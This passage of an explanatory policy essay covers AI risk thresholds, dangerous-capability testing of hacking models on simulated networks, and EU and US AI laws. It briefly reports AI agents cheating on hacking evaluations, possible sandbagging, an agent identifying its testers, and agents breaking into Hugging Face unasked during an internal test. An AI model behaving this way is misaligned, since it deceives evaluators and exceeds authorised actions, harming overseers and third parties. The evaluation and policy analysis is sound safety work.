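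Whether a model crosses the line therefore depends heavily on the number of runs. A model that completes the attack 2% of the time has an 18% chance of crossing the line in 10 runs and an 87% chance in 100. Anterola and colleagues do want testers to fix the number of runs in advance. Kimi K3, which completed the attack once in ten tries, would apparently also cross the line if that run stayed within the budget. Since its weights are public, most of the safeguards that a threshold is meant to trigger would come too late.

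For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to propose a number. An attacker has to get through a series of stages, from choosing a pathogen to releasing it, so the chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. If that chance is one in 100,000 per attempt, and AI triples the chance of getting past a stage that mainly requires information, the overall chance rises to three in 100,000. With ten attempts a year and a million deaths from a success, expected deaths would rise from 100 to 300 a year. Nobody knows whether the original chance is closer to one in 100,000 or one in 10 million, and in the second case expected deaths would rise from 1 to 3 a year.

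Treating each stage as a single obstacle can also make the chance of success look too small. Someone who fails to synthesise a pathogen might get it from a culture collection or from the environment. If an attacker can try two independent routes that each work 10% of the time, the chance of getting past that stage is 19%.

### Training compute as a stand-in

Capability tests and risk estimates take a lot of work, so some laws start with a threshold for the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, such as the European Union's 10^25. More training compute has generally produced more capable models, and a developer can estimate the amount before training begins. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's legal obligations, depends on such thresholds, while OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not.

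The training-compute count leaves out everything people do with the model after training. A model trained with 4 × 10^24 operations is below the European threshold, but an inexpensive enhancement with a compute-equivalent gain of 5 would let it perform on some task like an unenhanced model trained with 2 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. A larger token budget at test time can also improve results without adding to the training total. OpenAI wrote in its 2025 framework that advances in reasoning could already bring new abilities "without as much training as the previous paradigm".

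Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that a threshold is only meant to select which models deserve a closer look. A false alarm then only means extra testing for the developer, and small developers avoid the expense. Defenders can add that most enhancements also work on the largest models, which therefore stay ahead. The first reply holds as long as nobody treats a model below the threshold as safe. The second shows that the largest models are the most capable, but a smaller model with enhancements may still be dangerous. A regulator who wanted to catch every model with a gain of 5 would have to lower the threshold to 2 × 10^24 and examine many more harmless models.

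Of the three kinds of threshold, compute is the most purely a property of the model, because it stays the same no matter who uses the weights or how. This also makes it the least useful for judging how dangerous a particular release would be.

### Which threshold is hardest to argue away

The main advantage of a capability threshold is that testers can measure the ability before release and other laboratories can repeat the test. A developer will find it hard to explain away a score above a limit it set in advance. Vague wording weakens this advantage. Anterola and colleagues report that, in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic conceded that "many models already" cross its upper biological and chemical threshold if its wording is taken at face value. It said this very literal reading did not match the risks the policy was about, and concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold.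 Anthropic may well be right about the risk, but its judgement of that risk, rather than the threshold, decided the matter.

Anthropic's policy has moved in this direction more generally. The first version defined capability levels and committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next one, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Version 3.2, from April 2026, no longer lists in advance the tests that would show that a model has crossed a biological or chemical threshold. It instead calls for a "compelling argument" that the model does not significantly raise the likelihood that individuals or small teams will cause a catastrophe. An argument can take context into account, which a test score often cannot. But it is also easier to write a persuasive argument than to change a test score. As a partial check, Anthropic gave its Long-Term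 Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports.

Risk estimates are closer to what people care about, but their inputs are much less certain. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, list open questions at almost every stage, including which data to use, how detailed a risk model should be, how to get numbers from experts, how to check the result, and who should update it. Nuclear engineers can list most of the ways a plant might fail and estimate the probability of each, but a general-purpose AI system has too many uses for that. Established methods for estimating cyber risk don't transfer well either, because they assume human attackers whose abilities are fairly stable.

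A developer who wants to release a model can therefore move a risk estimate across the threshold by changing an assumption that outsiders cannot check, as the change from 10% to 15% did in the invented example. This is a good reason to let a capability test decide when extra precautions begin, and to fix its tools, budget and number of runs beforehand. The release decision should still take risk into account, because a capability test alone gives the same result whether the model is limited to vetted users or released for download.

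OpenAI's procedure already combines an assessment of the model with one of its deployment context. An outside laboratory with enough access could repeat the tests and check whether Astra deserves its Critical rating. It could not check in the same way whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, because OpenAI has not given a number for how much risk would be too much.

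## What follows for dangerous-capability testing

AISI, an outside laboratory, has since tested Astra and its successor after switching off their hacking safeguards. According to its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both models broke into the hardest simulated company network that AISI had built, without help, in every attempt they completed. AISI warned that the results do not reflect public use.

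A dangerous-capability test is meant to measure the model, but model weights cannot act on a network by themselves. Testers have to choose a scaffold, a computing budget, a target and a starting point, and decide whether to leave the safeguards on. Each choice affects the score, so nobody can tell from the score alone how a real attack would go.

### Two simulated networks

AISI tests models on simulated networks it calls cyber ranges. One of them, The Last Ones, involves a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers the April 2026 test, which allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16.

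Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. But it got stuck in the ordinary office-computer part, so AISI learned little about how well it attacks industrial equipment. A later version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. With so few attempts, the rise from 3 to 6 completions of The Last Ones between versions could be chance.

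AISI spent five months building the harder range, Zero Energy. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated fault cut short its twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Zorz (2026) notes in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that AISI devoted much of its technical report to caveats. The table compares the conditions of the two tests and gives the likely effect of each condition on the success rate, relative to a real attack.

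| Condition | The Last Ones (April) | Zero Energy (December) | Likely effect on success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Way in | AISI planted one | None planted | Planting one raises it |
| Security staff | None | None | Raises it |
| Automatic defences | Mostly missing | Protection software on, but one Windows defence off and updates from before September | Gaps raise it |
| Starting point | Access to the network | No login details, but extra access through a setup error | Raises it, compared with an outsider |
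| Hacking safeguards | Not stated in AISI's April post | Off | Raises it, compared with ordinary customers |
| Budget | Up to 100 million tokens | 73.1 million in GPT-6.2 Astra's median run | A tight limit lowers it |
| Human guidance | None | None | Lowers it |
| Size | Small | Small, with no cloud services or real users | Could go either way |

Nobody has measured how large these effects are, so there is no way to add them up and correct the score.

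AISI described the December result as "a floor, not a ceiling". That is true of the models' ability, since a better scaffold or more computing could only improve on the best result so far, but not of their success against real companies, which might notice the intruder and cut it off. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the test did not cover whether the models could avoid detection, keep their access or cause real damage on a live network. AISI also did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

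AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating, in particular the criterion about new attacks on hardened targets. In April, AISI had concluded more narrowly that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, weakly defended systems once it had network access.

The setup error matters less when comparing models. Sol presumably had the same head start and still failed, so the gap between it and the two Astra models probably comes from the models themselves. But AISI adds that Sol might have done better with more time, more tokens or different prompts, so its failure doesn't show that it can't break into such a network.

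Zero Energy has automatic protection, but nobody responds to an alarm, which could distort even the comparison between Astra and Sol. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra averaged 52% and Sol 51% on evasion tasks, while on long, multi-stage attacks Astra averaged 59% and Sol 27%. If getting past a real company's defences depends heavily on evasion, the two models may perform more similarly against those defences than they did on Zero Energy. AISI had announced in April that it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time response.

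### Getting a model to show what it can do

Elicitation, or getting a model to show its full ability, used to vary considerably between AISI teams. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from July 2025, describes the checklist the institute adopted. Researchers start with a baseline and a pilot study, and keep test answers out of the material they use to improve the prompts. They fix gross failures, check that the agent uses its tools properly, and then work through the known post-training enhancements, including teams of agents that criticise one another. They also record what didn't help, so colleagues don't repeat it.

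AISI cites research in which elicitation techniques improved results as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would have. It also admits that elicitation is partly a craft.

The protocol also covers imitating particular attackers, who differ in their skill with these techniques, knowledge of the subject and computing power. A tester might imitate a novice by using a ready-made scaffold, plainly worded questions and a small budget. Imitating an intelligence agency would require a custom scaffold, prompts written by experts and a budget comparable to an agency's. Each set-up estimates the capability envelope for one kind of actor. A laboratory that ran only the agency set-up would learn what an agency could do, but could easily overstate the danger from everyone else.

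One of METR's assessments shows how much the set-up matters. METR measured the time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model from late 2025. A time horizon is the length of task that an agent completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person.

| Set-up or scoring | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's own Codex scaffold, on slightly different tasks | under 1 hour |
| METR's scaffold, with cheating counted as failure (main result) | 2 h 42 min |
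| The same, without seven faulty tasks | 3 h 28 min |
| The same as the main result, with cheating counted as success | 3 h 50 min |

A laboratory that relied on the developer's own scaffold would have reported less than half the main estimate. That estimate also had a wide 95% interval, from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR gave the model up to 32 million tokens per attempt, the most it had ever allowed, but saw only modest gains beyond 5 million.

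### Why scores come out too low or too high

Test scores are likely to be too low because a single problem, such as a broken task, a badly chosen scaffold or a refusal, can hide a model's full ability. After release, attackers may have months to find a better set-up than the one the tester had time to build.

A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. METR looked for signs of it in the model's written reasoning and found none, but called its evidence weak. METR also relied partly on OpenAI's statement that nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant abilities. To sandbag, a model has to realise that it is in a test, which is easier than one might hope. In April 2026 AISI reported that an agent inside its isolated research platform had identified the institute by name and worked out who one of the human operators was.

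Cheating can make scores too high, because an agent that finds the answer without breaking in scores as well as one that breaks in. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. Marking every cheated task as failed can hide real ability, because some cheating is hacking. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a test, and a tester who failed them for cheating would have recorded no ability in agents that had just broken into a real company. Someone has to read the records to decide what each instance of cheating shows about an agent's ability.

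Test tasks are also tidier than real-world ones. METR found that agents able to solve many hour-long programming tasks made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party, so it treats benchmark results as a rough upper bound on real-world performance. The same score can therefore be a lower bound on what the model could do in the test with better elicitation and a rough upper bound on what it would do outside the test.

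### A margin for later improvement

A test measures a model on one day, but a developer relies on the result for months. METR dealt with this by projecting OpenAI's progress forward. It simulated many versions of the past trend that were consistent with its data, and assumed that OpenAI might have had equally good models about two months before release. For each future date, it then took the value that 97.5% of the simulations stayed below.

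For April 2026 this gave a time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes, about five times the measured one. METR judged that even a 20-hour horizon would fall short of what an AI would need to speed up AI research more than tenfold, or to acquire and defend its own resources while people tried to stop it. The choices in the table therefore hardly mattered, since none of them raised the measured horizon above 4 hours.

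The margin is reliable only if the trend holds. METR had been making such projections for about eight months, and it excluded breakthroughs and unusually large increases in computing. Past trends have predicted progress in hacking poorly. AISI reported in the spring of 2026 that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete in its tests was doubling faster than before, and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends. It has raised its forecasts repeatedly since then.

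Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, expressed the margin in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better training methods. Anthropic planned to retest after every fourfold increase and wanted the tests to give a warning at about a sixth of the level at which it expected a dangerous ability. In the worst case, a model would reach the warning level just after one test and be at almost four times that level by the next, leaving a factor of only 1.5 for everything the testers had missed. That is small next to the 5 to 20 times that AISI mentions, though a developer that had already tried most of the known techniques would need a smaller margin.

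### Putting the context back

Testing a model with its safeguards off lets a developer estimate what someone who stole the weights could do. Before selling access, the developer also needs results with all safeguards on, ideally presented alongside the first set. OpenAI's figures for Astra are a good example because they give the share of requests the model fulfilled through both its normal service and vetted access. For Zero Energy, there are only results without safeguards.

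OpenAI's simulation of more than 54,000 Codex tasks is closer to ordinary use than a hacking exercise is, and it suits questions about how a model usually behaves. It is less useful for finding the limits of what the model can do, because few programmers ask for anything near those limits.

Field testing goes further and studies a system where people really use it. *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), by the British science ministry (DSIT) and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argues that synthetic environments give only a limited understanding, and describes work on using leading models to defend government systems. AISI's engineers have done something similar on a small scale, by having models look for configuration mistakes in the institute's own research platform. Both are defensive uses with the owner's consent. A field test of hacking without consent would be an attack, so testers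 will always learn more from this method about how AI can help defenders than about how it can harm strangers.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) made field testing one of three levels in its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme. At the first level, testers check whether an application does what its makers promise. At the second, red teamers try to make it break its rules. At the third, field testing, people use it under fairly normal conditions. The pilot used harmless stand-ins for risky applications. For example, an assistant that had to discuss television series without giving away the plot stood in for a system that must not reveal dangerous information.

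NIST meant the pilot mainly to try out the method, so it provides evidence about how to run field tests but little yet about how dangerous any model is. The stand-ins are also imperfect, because someone who wants to know how a series ends will give up much sooner than someone who wants a weapon, and developers train their models far harder to protect information about weapons than to protect spoilers.

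Systems also change after the test. Stormbreaker, a US Department of Energy tool, lets testers vary one component at a time, such as the instructions, tools or environment, and measure the effect. It can also make a scenario steadily harder until the model fails. AISI similarly plans to give the next version of Zero Energy two starting points, one outside the network and one inside, so that it can test breaking in separately from moving around afterwards.

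This suggests that a company running an agent should retest it after adding a tool or permission, changing the scaffold or connecting another model, even if the weights are the same. The company can't test every combination, so it should probably start with changes that give the agent a new way to affect something outside the company.

### Whether testing the model is worth the trouble

If Snover is right that a component can be neither safe nor unsafe, then Zero Energy cannot have shown that Astra is unsafe. The objection holds in one respect. A hospital cannot infer from twelve successes in twelve attempts how likely someone is to break into its network, because that depends on who tries, what they can get the model to do, and who is watching.

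But testers can also use a fixed range to compare models, and most of the missing context matters less for that. AISI learned that, on a network with no planted weakness, two new models reliably do what an older one did not do at all. It also reported that the two Astra models carried out original security research, which it had not seen before in its ranges. Defenders can act on these findings without knowing the exact risk to any one company. Narayanan and Kapoor, who deny that safety is a property of models, want testing so that defenders learn early what attackers will be able to do.

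Switching the safeguards off is the right choice when testing for early warning. If open-weight models, which anyone can run without filters, stay six to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, one as capable as GPT-6 Astra would be available to download in the spring of 2027. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments, and after the April test AISI advised installing updates promptly, controlling access and keeping thorough logs.

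The warning could have come earlier. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for almost three months when AISI published its result, although OpenAI had rated it Critical before the release. AISI had expected the range to stay difficult for some time, but the models solved it the first time it was used. If every new model passes a range, the results show only that the models' abilities exceed what it tests, and building the next one may take another five months.

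A model's failure at a dangerous task is much weaker evidence about its capabilities than a success, because a few attempts can easily miss a rare success, and a better scaffold might have made success common. Model-level tests are therefore good at showing that a danger has arrived but poor at ruling one out, which is a problem for developers who want to use them to justify a release.

### What a test report has to disclose

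Headlines can easily leave out the conditions of a test. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) takes its headline from the model's fastest run on Zero Energy, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median, given further down, was 15.4 hours and $168. Thesis9 points out that some coverage also compared the model's five hours with the five months that people had needed, although those people were building the range rather than attacking it.

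A result carries over to another setting only if readers can compare the conditions with their own. They need at least the following:

- The exact version of the model. Constantin reports that AISI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra took place on 10–13 November, before the release, and OpenAI told The Guardian that it launched the model with tighter safeguards.
- The scaffold and tools, and how much work the testers put into improving them.
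- The budget, the number of attempts and the outcome of each, including any that ended early.
- Which safeguards were on.
- The target's defences, the age of its software and the starting access, with any mistakes the testers discovered later.
- How much help people gave the model.
- How the testers scored cheating and faulty tasks.
- What the developer told the testers, and whether it could change the report.

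METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post, and that METR had not verified the company's assurances. Readers can reasonably trust the result a little less for these reasons, though neither makes it wrong.

With this information, a hospital's head of security could make some use of Zero Energy. The hospital probably has older machines than the simulated company, which would make it an easier target. It also has cloud accounts and perhaps staff who respond to alarms at night, neither of which AISI tested. Most attackers would have to get past OpenAI's filters first. These facts don't give a probability, but they suggest spending money on the night staff, since every model that succeeded did so with nobody watching.

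Testers can publish all of this without describing the attacks. Irregular left out the technical details of the flaws Astra found because people may still be running the affected software. But it disclosed that one attack on a browser had worked with an important protection switched off. Anyone who uses that browser needs to know about the protection, while the missing details would mainly help someone repeat the attack.

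## What follows for laws that set risk tiers by use

A test report can list the conditions under which a model succeeded and let readers compare them with their own, but lawmakers have to decide in advance which conditions create duties, and for whom. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, mostly bases its rules on what an AI system is for. This puts much of the contextual view into law, but the Act also has separate rules for models.

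### Sorting systems by purpose

The Act relies on a system's "intended purpose", which is the use its provider has in mind, including the context and conditions. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and sells it under its own name. An organisation that uses the system in its work is a deployer. Regulators establish the purpose from the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents, so two products that run on the same weights can fall into different tiers.

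| Tier | Examples | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Social scoring; inferring employees' or pupils' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons | Nobody may sell or use the system for this |
| High-risk | Ranking job applicants, assessing people's credit, deciding who gets benefits | Duties for the provider and the deployer |
| Transparency | Chatbots, deepfakes | People must be able to tell that they are dealing with AI |
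| Everything else | Spam filters, most coding assistants | Almost no specific duties |

Under the EU AI Act, a system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a lift or a medical device. It can also be high-risk because its purpose is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. A listed system can be exempt from the high-risk tier if it does only a minor job, such as sorting incoming documents, but not if it profiles people.

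The provider of a high-risk system must look for risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, and reduce them. It must also check the system's data, design the system so a person can oversee it, and assess whether it meets the rules before selling it. The deployer must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, keep logs, and tell people when the system helps make decisions about them. The Dutch benefits system that wrongly accused thousands of families would probably have been high-risk under these rules, whatever algorithm it used, and the authorities would have had their own duties even if they had bought it from someone else.

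The weakness is that the provider describes the purpose, so it could sell a system as a general office assistant while its customers use it to choose staff. To address this, the Act makes anyone who changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk its provider, with all the provider's duties.

### Models without a purpose

The European Commission's original 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. After ChatGPT appeared, the EU "scrambled to modify its AI Act", according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. A model that writes poems, programs and legal letters has no single purpose that a regulator could look up on a list. Treating every such model as high-risk would have burdened many harmless products, while treating none as high-risk would have left the developer with no duties, even though thousands of companies might depend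 on its work.

Lawmakers therefore added rules that apply to the model, however the provider sells it. Every provider of a general-purpose model must give technical information to the companies that build on it and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to a model's "high-impact capabilities" that has a significant effect on the EU market because of the model's reach or its foreseeable harm to health, safety, rights or society. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. This definition compares models with each other, so it measures a model's rank more than its danger. The most advanced model would qualify even if all models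 were weak. A model a year behind the leaders may no longer match them but could still be good enough to break into a badly defended hospital's computer systems.

The EU presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training passed a computing threshold, but the provider can argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. The criteria include how autonomous the model is, which tools it can use, and whether at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU have access to it. The number of businesses with access is a fact about deployment, so even the classification of models depends partly on context.

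Much more context comes back in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drew up in 2025. Providers can sign this voluntary code to show that they comply with the Act. Its chapter on safety and security sorts the sources of systemic risk roughly as follows:

- **Capabilities** include hacking, long-range planning and evading human oversight.
- **Propensities** include acting without regard for the law, resisting changes to the model's goals, and colluding with other AI systems.
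- **Affordances and other sources** include access to tools and computing power, the amount of human oversight, the release strategy, the number of users, and the balance between attackers and defenders.

The last group covers most of the deployment context. Under the code, test scaffolds and tools should also match what realistic attackers could build, which comes close to measuring a capability envelope. But the provider has to do all this for customers it has never met, and it can only guess which servers a hospital will connect to an agent. The high-risk tier handles that part better because it gives the hospital duties too.

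### What the 2026 amendment changed

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the EU AI Act and has been in force since 27 July 2026. The dates below come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* and *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, except the date for older models, which comes from the website artificialintelligenceact.eu.

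| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their explicit consent, or material showing child sexual abuse |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 |
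| 2 December 2027 | Duties for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products (originally 2 August 2027) |

The high-risk tier is the core of the Act, yet it now starts more than two years after the rules for AI models, which lawmakers added late in drafting. Until December 2027, the Act does little to regulate companies that use AI to choose staff, unless they do something on its prohibited list.

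The new ban on intimate images follows the Grok scandal. It applies to the system, which seems right because a company can refuse all requests for such images or build consent checks into its product.

The amendment also limits the role of the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models. When one company makes a model and a system that runs on it, the AI Office supervises both. According to AKOS, this no longer includes AI in regulated products, AI in the administration of justice, or systems used by police, border authorities and financial institutions. National authorities supervise those.

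### Two meanings of "regulate use"

In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (Perault, 2025), Matt Perault of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argues against regulating models. The firm invests in technology start-ups, so it has a commercial interest in lighter rules for them. He argues that governments have long regulated what people do with a technology, not how engineers make it. If someone hurts a person with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker and does not prescribe how to make hammers. Governments also imposed no regulatory duties on the protocols behind email and websites, but users who broke the law were still liable.

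He adds that rules for developers favour large companies, which can afford the lawyers, and do not directly protect anybody. Fraud and discrimination are already illegal, so he would train prosecutors to handle cases that involve AI.

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, made a different argument when he vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid mass casualties or more than $500 million of damage. Newsom objected that it ignored whether anyone was using a model in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions. He also warned that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. The first objection supports rules based on use. The second shows only that size is a poor measure of danger, and a better test of the models would answer it.

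Perault and the EU both talk about regulating use, but they mean nearly opposite things. The policy writer Dean Ball explained the difference in a 2024 Hyperdimensional post, *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*. Use-level rules, such as the EU's, cover AI in schools, police departments, insurance and so on, one application at a time. Conduct-level rules, the kind Perault's hammer argument is about, forbid murder, theft or fraud whatever tool the criminal uses. Ball prefers conduct-level rules and would update them if AI made a new kind of crime possible.

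Ball gives the example of a demonstration in which a researcher pointed a phone's camera at his own face and GPT-4o guessed his mood. Using the model that way on employees at work would generally be illegal in the EU. Ball finds this absurd, because anyone may lawfully guess a colleague's mood from their face.

A manager notices a few faces in a meeting, while software can score every employee's face all day and keep the results, so the two are less comparable than they seem. But a legislature could pass a conduct rule that forbids employers to score their staff's emotions by any method. The two kinds of rule differ much more for harms that were already illegal, such as fraud, than for harms that only became practical with AI.

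Conduct rules usually work by having a court punish someone after the event. This works for phishing but poorly for an engineered virus, because punishment comes too late. It also does little when an AI agent breaks into a company and no person intended it.

### Regulating models, or the companies that make them

Advocates of rules for models point out that a general-purpose model has no intended purpose to classify. They can add that some harm comes before any use, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. They can also argue that rules for models are more practical, because only a handful of companies train the most capable models while an enormous number of organisations use them. A regulator therefore has far fewer places to inspect, and a correction at the source reaches every product built on a hosted model. In the exchange to which Ball was replying,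 the writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued that use-based rules lead to officials checking everybody's use of everything, whereas developers can comply with technology-based rules on their own.

That single point of control disappears once a developer publishes the weights. A rule for models also needs a way to identify the dangerous ones, and Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, think such rules fail to do this. SB 1047 would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. In the month the bill was vetoed, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that beat many larger ones at programming and was almost certainly trained with less computing than the bill's threshold.

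They also doubt that anyone can count training compute consistently. Lawmakers would have to decide whether to include failed runs restarted from a saved copy, or the compute used to generate artificial training data. If two states decided differently, the same model could fall under the law in only one of them. Basing the rule directly on dangerous properties would avoid the counting, but Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that experts still disagree about which properties matter, and that these would probably emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure.

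They would therefore base the duties on the company, for instance on how much it spends each year on AI research or computing. Five to ten American firms would qualify. A regulator could then examine the whole firm, including how it protects its algorithmic secrets and whether an employee could sabotage its safety systems, neither of which is a property of a model.

There is a good case for regulating the institution, since it chooses the training data, the scaffold for its products, the filters and the test environments. A rule for the institution can cover all of these without lawmakers first having to settle which one makes a model dangerous. Such a rule would have covered OpenAI's package server, for example.

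The proposal is weaker outside the big companies. A small firm that retrains a downloaded model to attack networks would spend far too little to be covered, and a hospital that buys an agent would have no new duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept part of this. They limit the proposal to the most advanced AI, and would keep rules for models and uses in a smaller role.

Ball's two positions are more consistent than they may seem. In the 2024 post, he already agreed that the Biden administration's reporting requirements for the largest models were basically fine. A commenter on the post, evidently Samuel Hammond, whose theses Ball was criticising, pointed out that preferring conduct rules to use rules is compatible with selecting a few laboratories for oversight.

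### What American laws and bills attach their duties to

In 2025, California enacted SB 53, a successor to SB 1047. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and report the most serious incidents to the state. The law therefore uses a model's training compute to determine which developers it covers, and their revenue to determine how much they must do.

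SB 53 also limits which harms it attributes to a model. It covers catastrophic risks, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. It excludes harm a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not "materially contribute". It also excludes information that people could get in much the same form without a model, which amounts to a marginal-risk test. A court applying these clauses would have to decide how much of a harm was due to the model, and the law gives no method for doing so.

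New York's RAISE Act is similar after its amendments and sets a 72-hour limit for reporting incidents. CSIS sees a consensus forming around published safety frameworks.

The International Center for Law & Economics' *Regulating the Tool or the Trouble?* surveyed state AI bills and found that roughly three-quarters regulate what people and organisations do with AI rather than how developers design or train models. But the survey's summary warns that calling a bill a conduct rule can mislead. A bill against fraud that makes developers jointly liable for their customers' frauds sounds like a conduct rule, yet it forces developers to change their models.

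This distinction mattered in Congress. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft from June 2026, would have overridden state laws on model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. If the survey is right, most state bills would have survived. Charlie Bullock still judged in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that the draft, though the best federal framework so far for AI safety, would do more harm than good because it overrode so much state law. The part on advanced AI became the FRONTIER Act in July.

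*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals Congress had by early December, none of which had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in place.

| Measure | Status | What brings the duties into play | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force | Training a very large model; more duties for rich developers | Publish a safety framework; report grave incidents |
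| RAISE Act (New York) | Signed; takes effect in January 2027 | Much the same | Much the same |
| FRONTIER Act | Revised bill | Developing advanced models; the July version set duties by the developer's size | Independent evaluation, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Releasing an advanced model | Get approval first |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Developing an advanced model, or using one inside the company | Meet federal standards, accept government testers, pay for harm from unintended actions |

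The MONITOR Act comes closest to a rule based purely on the model. Hashim and colleagues write that it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. In June, the government used export controls to take Claude Fable 5 away from its users, and an approval law would at least give such decisions a settled procedure.

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest beyond the model. Its outline includes civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). According to Hashim and colleagues, the government could also limit how fast a company's models gain abilities and require human oversight of its research.

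Anthropic has privately offered lawmakers a narrower bill. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a power to block a model only when it poses a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The same model can pose an imminent risk in one deployment but not in another, so officials could not apply this rule using a capability score alone.

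### One agent, three jobs

Suppose a company in Munich buys a general agent that can read files, search the web and run commands. The agent's maker also developed the model inside it.

A manager asks an AI agent to rank 400 job applicants. Recruitment is listed in Annex III of the EU AI Act, so from December 2027 this will be a high-risk use. If the maker sells the agent for recruitment, the maker is the provider and the manager's company is the deployer. If the maker's instructions rule out recruitment, the company becomes the provider because it has changed the agent's purpose. It would then have to document and assess a system whose weights it has never had access to, and it may not realise this because the change took only one request from a manager. Until December 2027, the applicants have to rely on discrimination and data protection law.

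On Tuesday the agent repairs the payroll program. The high-risk duties do not apply because coding is not on the list of high-risk uses. Yet the agent could do more damage during the repair, when it runs commands on a server that holds everyone's salary, than when it ranks applicants, which only requires it to read documents and write a list. The repair gets a lower tier because the law sorts uses by purpose, and the repair's purpose is harmless even though the agent's permissions make it dangerous.

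If an employee tells an AI agent to break into a competitor's network, no risk tier covers that use, since no provider lists hacking as an intended purpose. Computer crime law applies to the employee, and the rules for models with systemic risk apply to the model's maker, which had to assess and reduce the hacking risk in advance. If the employee had instead downloaded a model and removed its refusals, most of the protection from the rules on the maker would be gone.

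In a fourth, harder case, the maker is testing its next model internally, and the agents break into the competitor's network without being asked.

| Rules | Ranking applicants | Repairing software | Break-in that a user orders | Break-in that nobody orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU use tiers | High-risk, from December 2027 | Almost nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| EU rules for models with systemic risk | Little | Little | Maker must assess and reduce the risk | Weak before the model is on the market |
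| Laws on conduct | Employer answers for discrimination | Ordinary liability for bad work | User commits a crime | No human intended it |
| SB 53 | Nothing | Nothing | Maker needs a safety framework | Framework must cover internal use; few incidents are reportable |
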